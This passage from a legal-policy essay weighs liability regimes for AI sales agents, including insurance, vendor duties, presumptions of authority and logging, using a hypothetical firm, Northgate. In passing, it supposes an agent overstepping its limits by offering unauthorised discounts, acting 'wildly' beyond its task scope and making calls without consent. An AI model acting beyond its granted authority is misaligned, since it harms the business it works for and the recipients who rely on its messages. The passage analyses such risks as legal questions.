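Requiring insurance would help most with firms that cannot pay. The firm with $400,000 to lose saves only $32,000 by buying the $60,000 control. If it must carry $1 million of cover and victims always claim, its insurer expects to pay out $100,000 without the control and $20,000 with it. The insurer could therefore reduce the premium by up to $80,000 if the firm has the control, which would make the control worth buying.

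This works only if the insurer can check that the control exists and keeps working. If it charges every firm the same premium, the firm saves nothing by being careful, whereas without insurance it would have saved $32,000. Requiring insurance would then compensate victims but make accidents more likely.

Insurance also does not make claims easier to bring. If victims recover only half the time, the insurer can cut the premium by no more than $40,000, so the firm again skips the control. Cover may also be hard to find because some insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary policies.

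Herbosch suggests mandatory insurance or public subsidies for a different reason. Some AI systems benefit people who never pay for them, as when a medical tool helps develop treatments for future patients, and making developers bear every loss might discourage such work. This reason applies poorly to Northgate's sales emails, which mostly benefit Northgate. Compulsory insurance would be easier to justify if it covered only firms that send very large numbers of messages and could not pay for the harm they cause.

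### Duties on vendors

The most modest proposal is to make vendors tell deployers more. Herbosch would assign a deployer more responsibility the more it knows about the system's limits. Vendors would then have a reason to publish error rates and test results, because full disclosure would shift some liability to their customers. Northgate could use those results to compare products before buying. Gabison and Xian think courts could hold deployers liable for carelessly selecting an AI agent, which would give deployers a reason to ask for the results.

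However, a vendor might disclose so much that no customer could use it. A 200-page list of possible failures would barely help Northgate choose a product, but it might help the vendor in court. The duty would need to focus on information a buyer can act on, such as how often the agent exceeded its limits in realistic tests.

Some scholars would set standards for the product itself. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would build agents that check constraints, are open about uncertainty, confirm the plan as work proceeds, and keep logs. At Northgate, such an agent might check a discount against the 10% limit, say that it had found no fire certificate, and ask a manager before offering anything unusual.

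Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues go further and want AI agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the user's goal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such an agent might refuse a manager's order to invent a deadline. It could do less to prevent a call without consent if Northgate's records wrongly showed that the builder had agreed.

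A vendor duty would change the earlier calculation most if contracts could not cap the liability for breaking it. If the vendor owed the full $1 million whenever its defect caused that much harm, its $200,000 improvement would save it up to $8 million. But vendors might raise prices or stop serving small customers whose uses they cannot assess. The duty should therefore cover only failures in what the vendor controls, and the deployer should remain liable to the person who received the message. That person could then claim from one business, and the two businesses could argue about their shares afterwards.

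### Presumptions about authority

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu proposes a presumption for disputes under the federal hacking law. When an AI agent visits a website on a user's instructions, a court would assume that the company providing the agent has the same right to enter as the user, unless the website showed that the company had used the visit for its own purposes.

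That proposal protects AI companies from liability for unauthorised access and does not cover an agent's authority to make contracts, but a similar presumption could help people who receive business messages. A court could presume that a message from Northgate's real account had Northgate's authority, unless Northgate proved that the recipient knew or should have known otherwise. The builder who was offered 25% off would no longer have to find evidence of how Northgate had presented its agent to customers.

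If this raised the chance of paying from 50% to 80%, the $60,000 control would save $64,000, and Northgate would buy it even if damages stayed the same. The presumption would not help with losses that nobody notices. It also should not apply automatically to bank details that an attacker planted, because the customer can often prevent that loss with a phone call.

A broad exception to liability could undo the benefit. Hyperdimensional would generally hold users responsible for their agents, but not when an agent "wildly violates the scope" of its task. If Northgate could use that exception against outsiders, it would have less reason to prevent its agent's worst errors than its ordinary ones. The law of mistake already protects a seller from a buyer who can see that a 60% discount is an error, so an exception based on what the recipient knew is safer than one based on how badly the agent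 behaved.

Records could also affect who bears the burden of proof. The Regulatory Review describes Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill that would require consumer-facing agents to act under documented, limited and revocable permission and to keep records of their actions. Northgate's agent works for a business, so the bill may not cover it, but a court could apply the same idea by presuming against a deployer that kept no usable log. A log costs little compared with most controls, and with that presumption Northgate would no longer benefit from hiding its mistakes by not recording them.
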